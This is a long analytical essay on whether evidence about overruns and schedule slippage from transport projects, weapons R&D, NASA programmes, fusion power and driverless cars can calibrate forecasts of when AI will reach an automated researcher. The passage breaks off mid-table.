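### The dispute over baselines, sampling and causes

Flyvbjerg's transport figures come from a 2002 study of 258 projects. It found that 86% went over budget and that the average overrun across all the projects was 28%. In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018), Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui rejected both the figures and the explanation for them. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues replied at length in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018).

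Flyvbjerg and his critics disagree first about the baseline, the estimate against which to measure an overrun. Flyvbjerg uses the budget at the time of the decision to build. His critics prefer the budget in the construction contract, which comes later and usually gives a smaller overrun. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors answer that overruns measured from the earlier budget show whether decision-makers had good information, while those measured from the later one show how well the contractor performed. Both baselines are reasonable, but forecasters have to use errors from the same stage as the estimate they are correcting. Arup thought its own figures for the Edinburgh tram were probably too low because the tram plan was at an earlier stage than the projects used to calculate the uplifts.

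The critics say that the 258 projects don't represent transport projects generally and that the sample should have had 383. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree that the sample is unrepresentative, but they think the true overruns are larger, because managers of badly run projects have reason to hide their data. They also point out that Love's own study of 58 Australian projects found overruns in 95%. They are right that a large population doesn't require a larger sample. But they also argue that statistical significance shows the sample was big enough. Significance can't correct for missing projects, so the result still depends on their judgment about which projects are missing.

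Excluding extreme cases can make overrun records misleading, because outliers contain much of the information when the distribution has a fat tail. The Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, found that most projects cost close to what had been announced. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, the institute assumed no early overrun for the 68% of projects without early cost data and removed 56 of 542 projects as outliers.

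The dispute over what causes overruns matters most for AI. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui blame changes of scope and the complexity of large projects. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues reply that planners know about these problems and consistently underestimate them, either from honest optimism or because they want the project approved. One planner told the transport scholar Martin Wachs that he had repeatedly lowered his cost figures to please a local politician who was competing for a federal grant. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues also argue that honest errors would make estimates too high as often as too low, whereas most transport projects go over budget.

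The interviews are good evidence that some planners lie, but the second argument is weaker. Even if every estimate were honest and the estimates were right on average, governments would still tend to approve the projects that look cheap, which are disproportionately the ones whose estimates are too low. Most approved projects could then go over budget without any planner being biased. In the IT data, overruns and underruns are about equally common, so IT estimates look like honest errors by Flyvbjerg's own test, even though IT has the fatter tail.

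Both sides published again in 2019. In *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui argued that the evidence for the planning fallacy rests on methodological artefacts. In *On de-bunking “Fake News” in the post-truth era*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and Budzier accused the critics of statistical error. Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles in 2025 and judged the causes of overruns far from settled. Their review is calmer, perhaps because it has authors from both sides. Cantarelli had signed Flyvbjerg's 2018 reply, and Jeffrey Pinto had written with Love.

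In most of the comparisons in their review, reference-class forecasting beat conventional estimates, though many of the comparisons used few projects. But the method offered little improvement for Iceland's road authority because it already forecast well. A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that uplifts would have stopped some bad projects but also some good ones, with no overall economic gain. Sponsors can also defeat the method by submitting a lower estimate when they expect an uplift.

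Cantarelli and colleagues also report a more basic objection, that past data can measure known risks but not "unknown unknowns". This is only partly right, because the records of old tunnels cover the kinds of surprises that have already occurred in tunnel projects, though not kinds that would be new to every project in the class.

### How far the records apply to AI

Each project in these records had an approved scope and plan before timing began. Nobody has a design for a SAR, and several different designs might qualify. Engineers also already knew how to build railways, so delays in railway projects include little time spent finding out whether they could be built. Research that needs new science is a better comparison on this point, and its milestones have slipped by different amounts.

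Forecasters' incentives also differ. If transport planners understate costs to win funding, part of the uplift corrects for that understatement. An AI company seeking investment may have a similar reason to promise early dates, but an independent forecaster has much less reason to do so, and applying the full uplift to the independent forecast would put the date too late. If the critics are right that complexity causes most overruns, more of the uplift should apply to AI forecasts, whoever makes them.

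According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, IT budgets usually state the most likely cost and include a contingency of at most 15%. An AI forecast, by contrast, is often the median of a wide distribution and may already allow for unknown problems. An uplift would better suit a figure like Lifland's unadjusted model date, because that date is closer to a plan without contingency.

A project record also covers one team, whereas the date of a SAR depends on whichever company builds one first. If five companies each had an independent 80% chance of missing a certain date, the chance that all five missed it would be 33%. Their delays are correlated, since they read the same papers, buy similar chips and may lack the same idea, so the true figure would lie between 33% and 80%. Unlike a half-finished tunnel, a half-finished AI researcher might also speed up the work that remains.

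The records are most useful for the parts of an AI forecast that are ordinary construction. If a forecast assumes that a company will open a data centre with its own power station in 2029, the forecaster can look up how late comparable power stations were and adjust the opening date. This changes the forecast's final date only if the research has to wait for the data centre.

### The reference-class problem

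Any project belongs to many classes, which can lead to very different forecasts. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a publisher predicting a book's sales could compare it with other books by the same author, on the same topic or of the same general type. The broadest class has the most data but includes books with little in common, while the narrowest is the most natural comparison but may contain too few cases. In a study of 52 projects that Cantarelli and colleagues discuss, matching on more characteristics made forecasts more accurate but left fewer projects in each class, which made the results less reliable.

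For AI, the choice of reference class can affect the forecast more than everything else in it. If a plan puts a SAR ten years away, the typical delay for public IT projects would make it 12.4 years, and the average delay for hydroelectric power projects would make it 17.4. Kahneman's expert remembered teams that took seven to ten years to finish from the stage where his own team expected to need about two. The same ratio would turn ten years into 35 to 50, with a 40% chance of never finishing. The overrun data don't show which class is right, and whether any such multiplication is justified is a separate question.

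Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some questions have no usable reference class. For example, they thought an expert predicting when researchers would find an effective cure for leukaemia had to rely on the details of the case alone. The arrival of transformative AI looks more like the leukaemia question than like the sales of a novel. Still, people claim uniqueness too easily. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that IT projects were three times as likely to have extreme cost overruns if the people involved described them as unique. People may have been more likely to describe harder projects that way, but the description was no reason to ignore the records of other projects.

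A forecaster can limit the harm from a poor choice of reference class by writing down the criteria for the class before looking at the outcomes, and by reporting results for several classes. Another option is to give more weight to the most similar cases. Cantarelli and colleagues describe several ways to do this, though researchers have tested them on few real projects. The forecaster must still judge how similar each case is, but no longer has to either include it fully or leave it out.

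In a 2021 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that people use the phrase "outside view" too loosely. Forecasters had begun applying it to trend extrapolation, deference to experts, corrections for bias and even the feeling that a claim sounds too strange to be true. Studies showing that reference-class forecasting works for construction budgets are not evidence that most of these methods work. Kokotajlo advised people to drop the phrase and name the method they were using. Someone who says that "the outside view" puts AGI decades away may be relying on a record of comparable projects, or may only mean that the idea resembles old prophecies. If they are relying on a record, others can ask which projects it contains and how closely those projects resemble AI research.

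## How far research and development milestones slip

Research and development projects also run late, by amounts that depend heavily on how much of the technology is new. Researchers measure the delay with the slippage ratio, the actual time to a milestone divided by the time first forecast. A project due in four years that took six has a ratio of 1.5. Average ratios in the main studies range from about 1.1, for spacecraft built from well-tested parts, to almost 3, for new products at one drug company.

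### Weapons, drugs and chemical plants

In *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, the RAND economists Marshall and Meckling (1962) made one of the first careful comparisons of early forecasts for American weapon systems with the dates the systems became operational. All ten systems they studied were late, by an average of two years. They took between 1.1 and 2.5 times as long as forecast, with an average of 1.5. Where the records gave more than one possible date, Marshall and Meckling generally chose one that made the error look small, so the true ratios may have been higher.

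These forecasts were fairly short, ranging from about two to six years. The length of each original forecast is its delay divided by one less than its ratio. A forecast of ten years or more might slip by a different proportion.

Marshall and Meckling also left out invention. They studied how engineers turn ideas or components that have already worked in experiments into useful equipment. Developing a new jet aircraft would count, but developing the first jet engine would not. They did not think invention was any more predictable. If a forecaster's list for a SAR includes an idea that nobody has had yet, the average of 1.5 doesn't cover it.

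The weapons mostly came close to their promised performance, even though they were late and over budget. The military penalised contractors more for missing a performance requirement than for missing a date, so when engineers ran into trouble, they usually took longer or spent more. A SAR forecast is similar, because the definition fixes what the AI must be able to do and only the date can change.

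Peck and Scherer (1962) found in *The weapons acquisition process* that twelve weapon programmes took, on average, about 1.36 times as long as first forecast. Commercial research can overrun by more. In 1971 Edwin Mansfield and colleagues reported that new products took about 1.6 times as long as planned at one American drug company and almost three times as long at another.

Many studies of new technology measured only cost, which is an imperfect guide to delays. Williamson, reviewing research on defence procurement, cites a correlation of 0.57 between cost and schedule overruns in weapons programmes. Squaring that gives 0.32, so cost overruns account for only about a third of the variation in delays.

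With that caution, the best cost study is *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), which covers 44 plants from 34 companies. Most of the plants used a new process to make chemicals or fuels or to treat minerals. Estimates made during the research stage averaged 49% of the final cost. The average rose to 62% at the next stage, then to 78%, 83% and finally 93%, when engineers had finished the detailed design.

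Inflation, new regulations, strikes and changes in what companies had asked the plant to produce together explained only about a quarter of the shortfall, though companies often blamed them. Most of the variation in the rest depended on how far the technology departed from earlier plants, how well the company had defined the site and the project, and how complex the plant was. Engineers kept finding problems that were missing from the plan, such as an impurity that required another cleaning step. Merrow and colleagues report that these problems often seemed obvious afterwards.

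The research stage also varied most in length. Research and construction both took about two years on average, but construction ranged from 4 to 53 months and research from 0 to 170. Some of that range reflects standard plants that needed no research and differences in size and complexity, so it doesn't measure forecasting error. Still, with a range this wide, the average is a poor predictor of how long research will take in a particular case.

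### Technology readiness levels

In the 1980s NASA introduced a nine-point scale for how well engineers have tested a technology. Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, used it to compare 28 NASA programmes. They averaged the starting readiness levels of each programme's components, weighted by each component's share of the programme's cost, and rounded down, so a programme averaging 4.62 counted as level 4.

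| Level | What engineers have done | Average slippage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed the basic principles | No data |
| 2 | Worked out a concept or use | No data |
| 3 | Shown by analysis and experiment that the key function is possible | No data |
| 4 | Made a component work in a laboratory | 78% |
| 5 | Made a component work in realistic conditions | 57% |
| 6 | Made a prototype work in realistic conditions, on the ground or in space | 20% |
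| 7 | Made a prototype of the system work in space | 19% |
| 8 | Finished the real system and passed its tests | 7% |
| 9 | Flown the system on successful missions | No data |

A slippage of 78% is a ratio of 1.78. Dubos and colleagues fitted a curve to the five averages:

average slippage = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × level)

On this curve, each additional level reduces the expected slippage by about 43%. The curve accounts for 94% of the variation (R² = 0.94) among five averages drawn from 28 programmes, but averaging hides most of the differences between programmes at the same level. At every level, including level 4, at least one programme finished almost on time. A second curve, fitted to the worst case at each level, gives a slippage of 209% at level 4, which means a total duration of more than three times the plan.

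These ranges allow a rough estimate of how well readiness predicts a single programme's delay. Dubos and colleagues assume that the standard deviation at each level is a quarter of the range. If that were right and each level had the same number of programmes, readiness would account for a little under half of the variance in delay between programmes. But with only about six programmes per level, the standard deviation is usually nearer 40% of the range, which lowers the share to about a quarter. Unproven technology is therefore a useful predictor of delay, but most of the variation has other causes.

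The difference still matters when choosing an allowance. The model assumes a bell curve at each level. With that assumption, a programme that adds 40% to its schedule has about a 20% chance of running over if it is at level 6 and about an 80% chance if it is at level 4.

Cost records show a similar pattern. Marshall and Meckling had technical experts classify 22 weapon systems by how large an advance each required. Two analysts separately adjusted the costs for inflation and the number of units built, and found that production costs rose to 1.3 or 1.4 times the early estimate for small advances, 1.7 or 1.8 times for medium ones, and between 3.4 and 5 times for large ones. When classifying the systems, the experts may have remembered which ones had gone badly. Three of the ten systems requiring large advances showed almost no increase, which Marshall and Meckling attribute to the earliest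 available estimates for those systems having been made late in development.

Recent American weapons programmes give weaker evidence in the same direction. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, tracks a set of programmes that are supposed to deliver within five years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of the 40 programmes that began between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technologies, generally level 6 or below. Eight current programmes started that way, and the technologies in seven of them are still immature. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter started with technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full production within five years. But it is a new version of an old aircraft, so it would probably have been easier to deliver anyway.

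Some obstacles to a SAR would be near the bottom of the scale. If continual learning is at level 2, extending the curve gives a ratio of about 3.7, but no programme in the sample started below level 4, so the data can't confirm that figure. Dubos and colleagues quote an earlier GAO statement that nobody can estimate how long a satellite will take while its critical technologies are still in the early stages of "discovery and invention". The scale also covers only components that someone has identified.

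### Abandoned and unfinished projects

A slippage ratio requires a finishing date, so most samples exclude projects that never finished. All ten weapons in Marshall and Meckling's schedule data became operational. Merrow and colleagues included only completed plants, but companies had built only four of the ten energy projects that the team looked at in an earlier phase of its work.

Counting unfinished projects as if they were on time also makes the record look better. GAO's *NASA* (2026) covers 18 major projects in development that are a combined 14 years behind their original dates, an average of only about nine months each. NASA sets these dates after technology development is supposed to be complete, so the figure leaves out much of the riskiest work. Most of the projects also haven't reached their original dates yet. Four finished during GAO's review. One was three months early and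 the others were 2.8, 3.0 and 3.8 years late, for an average delay of about 2.3 years.

A project can be in trouble for some time before its recorded delay changes. NASA's lunar lander programme had postponed two important demonstrations by more than a year, but GAO recorded no delay because the programme's official date had not moved. GAO also recorded no delay for an experimental electric aircraft that NASA had cancelled. NASA has also discontinued an upgraded version of its Moon rocket, which GAO will leave out of future totals.

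The weapons data have a similar gap. Of the Pentagon's largest programmes, 43 have delivered a usable system, after an average of 132 months, and another 17 expect to take an average of 149 months. The 149-month average excludes six programmes with no new delivery date, most of them because long delays have forced them to replan. GAO also describes three programmes that the Pentagon had ended or was considering ending, after more than five, seven and thirteen years of development.

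Survival analysis can include unfinished projects. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, so their full survival times are unknown. Suppose ten projects were each planned to take ten years. Six finished, after 10, 12, 14, 16, 20 and 25 years. Four are still running after 13, 15, 18 and 30 years. The six finished projects took a median of 15 years, a slippage ratio of 1.5.

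The analyst takes each finishing time in order and calculates what share of the projects that had lasted that long continued past it. Multiplying the shares up to a given time gives the chance that a project takes longer than that. A project that has been running for 13 years counts in years 10 and 12 but drops out before year 14, because nobody yet knows whether it will still be running then.

| Year | Projects in the count | Share that continued | Chance of taking longer |
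|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 12 | 9 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 14 | 7 | 6/7 | 69% |
| 16 | 5 | 4/5 | 55% |
| 20 | 3 | 2/3 | 37% |
| 25 | 2 | 1/2 | 18% |

The chance that a project is still unfinished first falls below 50% in year 20, so the median is 20 years and the ratio is 2.0. Treating the four unfinished projects as if they had all ended today would give a median of 15.5 years. The 20-year median is uncertain because there are so few projects, but it no longer leaves out the slow ones.

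This method assumes that a project still running after 13 years has the same prospects as any other project that has lasted 13 years. That assumption fails for abandoned projects, because sponsors tend to give up on the hardest ones. Abandonment matters most for the late side of a forecast. If sponsors had abandoned all four unfinished projects for good, half of the ten would still have finished by year 20, but the chance of finishing within 25 years would be 60% rather than the 82% in the table.

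The effect is weaker in an AI forecast, because one company can give up on an approach and another can still build a SAR.

### Research that finished early

The Human Genome Project, an international effort to read the sequence of human DNA, began in October 1990 with a plan to finish in 15 years. Its leaders announced its completion in April 2003, after twelve and a half years, which gives a slippage ratio of about 0.83.

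The Human Genome Project began with a working method for reading DNA, which Frederick Sanger had published in 1977. Most of the remaining work was to make the method cheaper and apply it to about three billion letters. Laboratories could divide the genome into pieces and read them at the same time, so a difficult piece didn't hold up the others. They could also check whether they were on schedule by counting how much they had read. Much faster machines arrived in the late 1990s. In 1998 the founders of Celera, a private company, said they would sequence the genome within three years, and later that year the public project brought its own target forward to 2003.

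Covid-19 vaccines had similar advantages. In early 2020 American health officials expected a vaccine to take 12 to 18 months, but regulators authorised the first ones that December, about 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Researchers had already spent years working on related coronaviruses and on mRNA, the molecule that several of the vaccines use. Governments also paid for manufacturing before the trials had finished, so steps that normally happen in sequence could overlap. People remember both projects partly because they were early, so the two cases aren't evidence of how often research beats its schedule.

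The genome project's early finish also depended on where its leaders set the endpoint. The 2003 sequence left out about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the existing machines could not piece together. Other researchers filled those gaps in 2022, apart from the Y chromosome, using newer machines that read much longer pieces of DNA. Measured to that date, the work took more than 31 years, which makes the ratio about 2.1. Scaling up the old method was enough for the first 92%, but the rest required a new one.

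## Fusion power: predicted dates and what delayed them

A fusion power plant would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, usually two forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium. The nuclei repel each other, so the fuel must reach more than 100 million degrees. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of free nuclei and electrons. Physicists either confine the plasma with magnets, most often in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak, or use lasers to compress a capsule of fuel so fast that it burns before it flies apart. They measure performance by Q, the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. A power plant needs a Q well above 1 because it loses energy when it turns heat into electricity and uses more to run its own equipment.

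People have predicted dates for fusion since the 1950s. In the table, "projected" ratios use the current official date and will rise if that date slips again. "Over" means nobody had reported reaching the milestone as of the latest news, which is from August or September 2026 for the two companies.

| Forecast | Milestone and date | Outcome | Slippage ratio | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
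| Homi Bhabha, 1955 | Controlled fusion energy by 1975 | No power plant yet | Over 3.5 | Unlisted: turbulence in the plasma |
| US plan, 1976 | TFTR tokamak running by mid-1981 | December 1982 | 1.3 | Ordinary construction delay |
| US plan, 1976 | Demonstration reactor in 1998, if funded | None | Condition not met | Money, then physics |
| ITER, 2006 | First plasma in 2016 | Now 2034 | 2.8 projected | Organisation and manufacturing |
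| ITER, 2010 | Deuterium-tritium fusion in 2027 | Now 2039 | 1.7 projected | Organisation and manufacturing |
| National Ignition Facility, 2009 | Ignition by September 2012 | December 2022 | 3.9 | Listed physics that proved harder |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2021 | SPARC tokamak running in 2025 | Not yet running | Over 1.1 | Construction |
| Helion, 2021 | Net electricity as soon as 2024 | Not shown; goal since weakened | Over 1.5 | Undisclosed |

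### The first forecasts

Bhabha, an Indian physicist, made his prediction while presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva. Physicists already knew roughly how hot the fuel had to be and how long they had to hold it, but much less about how a hot plasma behaves. An electric current through a plasma squeezes it into a narrow column, but any slight bend in the column grows until the plasma hits the wall, often within millionths of a second. Theorists had described this instability by 1954. When experimenters suppressed it, heat still escaped far faster than collisions between particles could explain, because small-scale turbulence carried it outwards. Hardly anyone had allowed for that, and physicists spent decades learning to predict it.

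Instabilities also produced a false success. In January 1958 British scientists announced that their ZETA machine was emitting neutrons, and the laboratory's director, John Cockcroft, said he was 90% certain that they came from fusion in a hot plasma. Within months his colleagues found that the neutrons came from a small number of nuclei accelerated by instabilities, and that the plasma as a whole was too cold to produce them.

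Progress improved after 1968, when Soviet physicists reported much higher temperatures in a tokamak. By the 1970s, fusion power was clearly possible but very hard, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*.

### The 1976 plan and the missing money

The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) is unusual because it gives a date for a demonstration reactor under each of five levels of funding, instead of a single date.

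| Funding level | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| I. Research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | No figure |
| II. Moderate growth | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

From level II to level IV, going faster costs slightly less overall, because a shorter programme pays its running costs for fewer years.

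The planners also let the date depend on the physics. At level III, their optimistic case for the tokamak ended in 1995 and their pessimistic case, which added another large experiment, ended in 2005. If the results available by 1979 were poor, they gave no date and planned to reassess in 1982. They were right to allow more time for delay (seven years) than for early success (three years), and to include some chance of no reactor.

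Supporters of fusion often say that these forecasts never failed, because the funding they required never came. They are right about the funding. The 1998 date required $755 million in 1982, and even level II required $403 million. Congress provided about $450 million that year, worth roughly $300 million in 1978 dollars, and the budget shrank further from the mid-1980s. This funding was closest to level I, at which the planners had warned that a practical system might never be built. It is therefore unfair to count the lack of a reactor in 1998 as a wrong forecast.

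Full funding might still not have produced a reactor in 1998. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), which the government did pay for, started only about a year and a half late. But its designers had hoped for a Q of about 1, and its best experiments in 1994 reached less than 0.3. In the early 1980s, physicists found that a tokamak holds its heat less well the more strongly they heat it. The planners had listed 21 areas of work, starting with how performance scales with size, current, density and temperature, but the list did not include this result. In 1982 a German team found a way of running a tokamak, now called H-mode, that roughly doubled how long it kept its heat.

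At level III, work on the next big machine after TFTR would have started in 1979 and finished in 1985. Engineers would have settled much of its design before anyone knew about H-mode, and it would probably have fallen short of its goals. With more money, researchers would have found the problem sooner and been able to pay for a replacement. The reactor might therefore have come decades earlier than it will now, but 1998 was still an optimistic date.

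A forecast that depends on funding also needs a forecast of the funding. Suppose someone in 1976 accepted all the plan's dates, taking 2005 for level II, and gave a 40% chance to level I, 25% to level II, 20% to level III and 15% to the two fastest levels combined. They would have put the chance of a demonstration reactor at 35% by 1998 and 60% by 2005. The remaining 40% was the chance of level I funding, under which the reactor might never be built. Anyone who quoted only the 1998 date was assuming funding at level III or higher, which this forecaster thought unlikely.

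### ITER

ITER is a large tokamak that the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building in southern France. Its designers expect it to produce ten times as much fusion power as the heating power put into the plasma (a Q of 10). When the members signed their agreement in 2006, they expected the first plasma in 2016. The 2010 schedule moved the start to 2019, the 2016 schedule to 2025 and the 2024 schedule to 2034. Each of these four dates was nine or ten years away when it was set.

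The milestone also changed, from a brief test plasma in 2025 to the start of a machine in 2034 that should be much more complete. The date for deuterium-tritium fusion is a more consistent measure, and it has moved less, from 2027 to 2035 to 2039.

Organisation and manufacturing caused most of the delay. The members mainly contribute parts rather than cash, so factories on different continents had to make huge pieces that fit together within millimetres. Some sections of the vacuum vessel arrived with misshapen edges, and engineers found corrosion cracks in cooling pipes. The pandemic also slowed the work. Costs rose too. *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026) reports that Europe's share alone has grown by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion.

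ITER has never held a plasma, so physicists can't yet have discovered any unlisted physics problems by running it. On earlier tokamaks running in H-mode, they discovered that the edge of the plasma erupts in bursts that can damage the wall, and ITER's designers later added magnet coils to control them. Any surprises specific to a machine of ITER's size will come after 2034, and the projected ratios in the table don't account for them.

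Assembly has recently gone well. The sixth of the vessel's nine sections went in almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). The seventh followed in November, and Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) gives the second quarter of 2027 as the latest date for the last two.

### The National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California fires 192 laser beams into a metal cylinder a centimetre long. The hot cylinder gives off X-rays, which crush a capsule of fuel at its centre. Construction finished in March 2009, and the managers planned to reach ignition by the end of September 2012, meaning that fusion would release more energy than the lasers put in. In simulations, it released roughly ten times as much. By the deadline, the best shots had released a few thousand joules of fusion energy,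 from laser pulses of well over a million joules.

Physicists traced the shortfall to several effects:

- **Laser-plasma interactions.** The beams turned material inside the cylinder into plasma, which scattered some of the light back out and moved energy from one beam to another.
- **Asymmetric implosion.** Uneven X-rays squeezed the capsule more in some directions than in others, so less of its motion turned into heat at the centre.
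- **Instabilities in the capsule.** Tiny bumps on its surface grew as it collapsed and mixed cold material into the hot fuel.

Physicists had known about all three for decades, but their simulations underestimated the combined effect. They had also missed some of the details. For instance, the plastic membrane that holds the capsule in place is about a thousand times thinner than a hair, yet it left a mark that grew into a serious flaw during the implosion.

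Ignition took 3.9 times as long as planned, counting from the laser's completion, or about 2.5 times as long counting from 2006, when the ignition campaign formally began. Lack of money explains little of the delay, because the laser was already finished and running. The team changed the shape of the laser pulse, switched to diamond capsules and improved their quality, and on 5 December 2022 it got 3.15 million joules of fusion energy from 2.05 million joules of laser energy. By April 2025 it had raised this ratio, Q, to 4.13.

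The government has also been too pessimistic. In 2016 the agency that funds NIF wrote that the question was whether the existing facility could reach ignition, not when. The facility reached ignition six years later. After a missed deadline, the agency had good reason to expect more trouble, but the team turned out to be able to remove the remaining obstacles through steady improvement.

Even after ignition, fusion was still far from running a power plant. The lasers drew about 300 million joules from the grid for that shot. No fusion experiment has yet produced more electricity than its facility consumes (nuclear-news, *Nuclear fusion’s moment of truth*, 2026).

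### The private companies

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology spinout, is building a tokamak called SPARC. In 2021 the company expected SPARC to run in 2025. In August 2026 its chief executive said the machine was about 80% complete (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). Shankland, writing for the company that month, expected it to operate "in coming months" (2026, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*). The company has applied to connect its first power plant to the grid in the 2030s.

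The company worked on the hardest listed step first. Outside physicists had doubted that anyone could build the powerful superconducting magnets that SPARC needs, so the company tested a large prototype in 2021, before building the rest. It also designed SPARC for a Q above 10, although its first goal is to exceed 1. This leaves a margin in performance, not time, and SPARC could still reach that goal after an unexpected problem without a new machine. NIF's simulations predicted a similar margin in 2010, but the experiments did not achieve it. SPARC's forecast has better support because it draws on decades of measurements from other tokamaks, but nobody has run a tokamak at this combination of size and magnetic field.

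Helion, a company in Washington State, promised more and has slipped further. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) found that the company had changed the goal for its Polaris prototype from net electricity to "demonstrating electricity from fusion". A machine could meet the new goal while consuming far more electricity than it makes. Helion had also said that its first power plant, Orion, would supply Microsoft with electricity in 2028. On its website, the company now promises only "initial operations" that year, and an executive has ruled out full power before 2029 or 2030.

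Two physicists published papers in 2026 arguing that Helion's problem is more basic. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably can't release enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Karl Lackner doubted that the nuclei in a power plant could stay much hotter than the electrons around them, as Helion's design requires. Helion replies that it recovers energy more efficiently than they assume, and does so before the nuclei cool. It shares few results, so outsiders can't tell whether Polaris is late because of physics or engineering.

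### Whether fusion is always 30 years away

Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* traces one version of the joke in its title to the 1960s, when fusion was said to be 50 years away, and another to 1986, when it was said to be 25 to 30 years away. Both versions put fusion power in the 2010s. A physicist with 60 years in the field complained in Physics Today that a reactor was said to be 10 years away after 10 years of research, and 30 years away after 30. But he added that people used to tell the same joke about electric rocket engines, which now propel hundreds of spacecraft.

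*How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) tested the saying that fusion is always the same number of years away, using 45 publications from 1986 to 2022. It fitted a curve to the stated waits for a demonstration plant and concluded that the saying was wrong, because the expected wait had recently fallen. Adding each wait to its publication year gives a predicted date, which makes the forecasts easier to interpret.

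| Year | Expected wait on the fitted curve | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

The predicted date for fusion power moved back by 19 years between 1992 and 2002, faster than the one year per year implied by the joke that fusion is always the same number of years away. It then moved back by almost one year per year until the last decade, when it did not move.

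The data are too weak to support firm conclusions. About a dozen of the entries are versions of the joke itself, including one author's remark that fusion had been 50 years away "since I was a boy", which Takeda and colleagues entered as a forecast of 50 years. A straight line fitted to the data shows no statistically significant trend for either demonstration or commercial plants. The curve fits better, but in 2022 it implied a date of about 2040, whereas if it continued, the predicted wait would reach zero in about 2031.

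A 1989 publication put a demonstration plant 10 or 20 years away, one from 2005 gave a target of 2025, and one from 2016 said commercial fusion electricity was probably 10 years away. All three were wrong. Another forecast from 1989 could still be right. In it, a committee wrote that large-scale commercial use would come in 2015 at the earliest, and probably in 2030 or later.

### Which lessons apply to AI

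Fusion researchers learn slowly because their experiments are slow. The 1976 planners expected four large machines in a row, starting in 1981, 1985, 1991 and 1998, and each obstacle they had not listed could require another. If five such obstacles each required a new machine that took six years to build, they would add 30 years. An AI company can finish a small experiment in hours and a large training run in months. If each obstacle delayed it by six months, five would add two and a half years. The delay would be longer if an obstacle appeared only at a scale that required a new data centre.

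A steady trend in AI could stall, as one did in fusion. From the late 1960s to the late 1990s, a standard measure of tokamak performance, the product of density, temperature and the time the plasma keeps its heat, doubled about every two years. It then stalled for more than two decades, largely because the next step was ITER, a machine that would take a generation to build. A forecaster in 1995 could have drawn a smooth trend and missed this delay. AI training costs have also risen steeply, so a forecaster should ask what the next few steps on an AI trend would cost and who would pay.

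So far, AI companies have raised money much more easily than fusion projects have. A tokamak with a Q of 0.9 produces no electricity to sell, so its funders have to wait for the finished product, whereas an AI system that falls well short of a SAR can write code that customers pay for. Fusion start-ups raised a record $3.8 billion in private funding in the first eight months of 2026, according to nuclear-news, while the largest technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. Revenue from partial products makes a long period at "level I" less likely for AI, although investors could lose patience if that revenue stopped growing.

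Other parts of the fusion record apply more directly to AI forecasts. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a SAR in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, just as the 1998 fusion date assumed level III funding, so readers need to estimate how likely that condition is before they can use the date. Companies can also weaken the definition of an AI milestone, as Helion did with "net electricity", which is a reason to settle the definition when making the forecast. NIF's managers had listed the main physical obstacles and simulated them in detail, but still needed almost four times as long as planned. An AI forecaster who has listed continual learning as an obstacle should therefore add time for the chance that it is harder than it looks, as well as for obstacles missing from the list.

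## Driverless cars: predicted dates and what delayed them

Driverless cars run on AI, which makes them a closer comparison for AI forecasts than tunnels or fusion reactors. Between 2012 and 2019, several large car and technology companies announced when their driverless cars would be ready, and almost all were wrong. Driverless taxis do now carry passengers in 14 American cities.

Engineers grade driving automation from level 0 to level 5. A level 4 car drives without needing anyone to take over, but only in certain places or weather. A level 5 car could go anywhere a human driver can, and no company has built one. Many early promises did not specify a level.

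### What the companies promised

The slippage ratios in the table use the end of the promised period as the due date. "Over" means that nobody had kept the promise by December 2026. A robotaxi is a driverless taxi.

| Who and when | Promise | Outcome | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people can use driverless cars within five years | Waymo, formerly Google's car project, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 | 1.6 |
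| Nissan, August 2013 | Several commercially viable autonomous models by 2020 | Only driver-assistance systems, which need a person to stay alert | Over 1.8 |
| Ford, August 2016 | A taxi service in 2021 using cars with no steering wheel or pedals | Ford's partner Argo AI shut down in 2022 | Abandoned |
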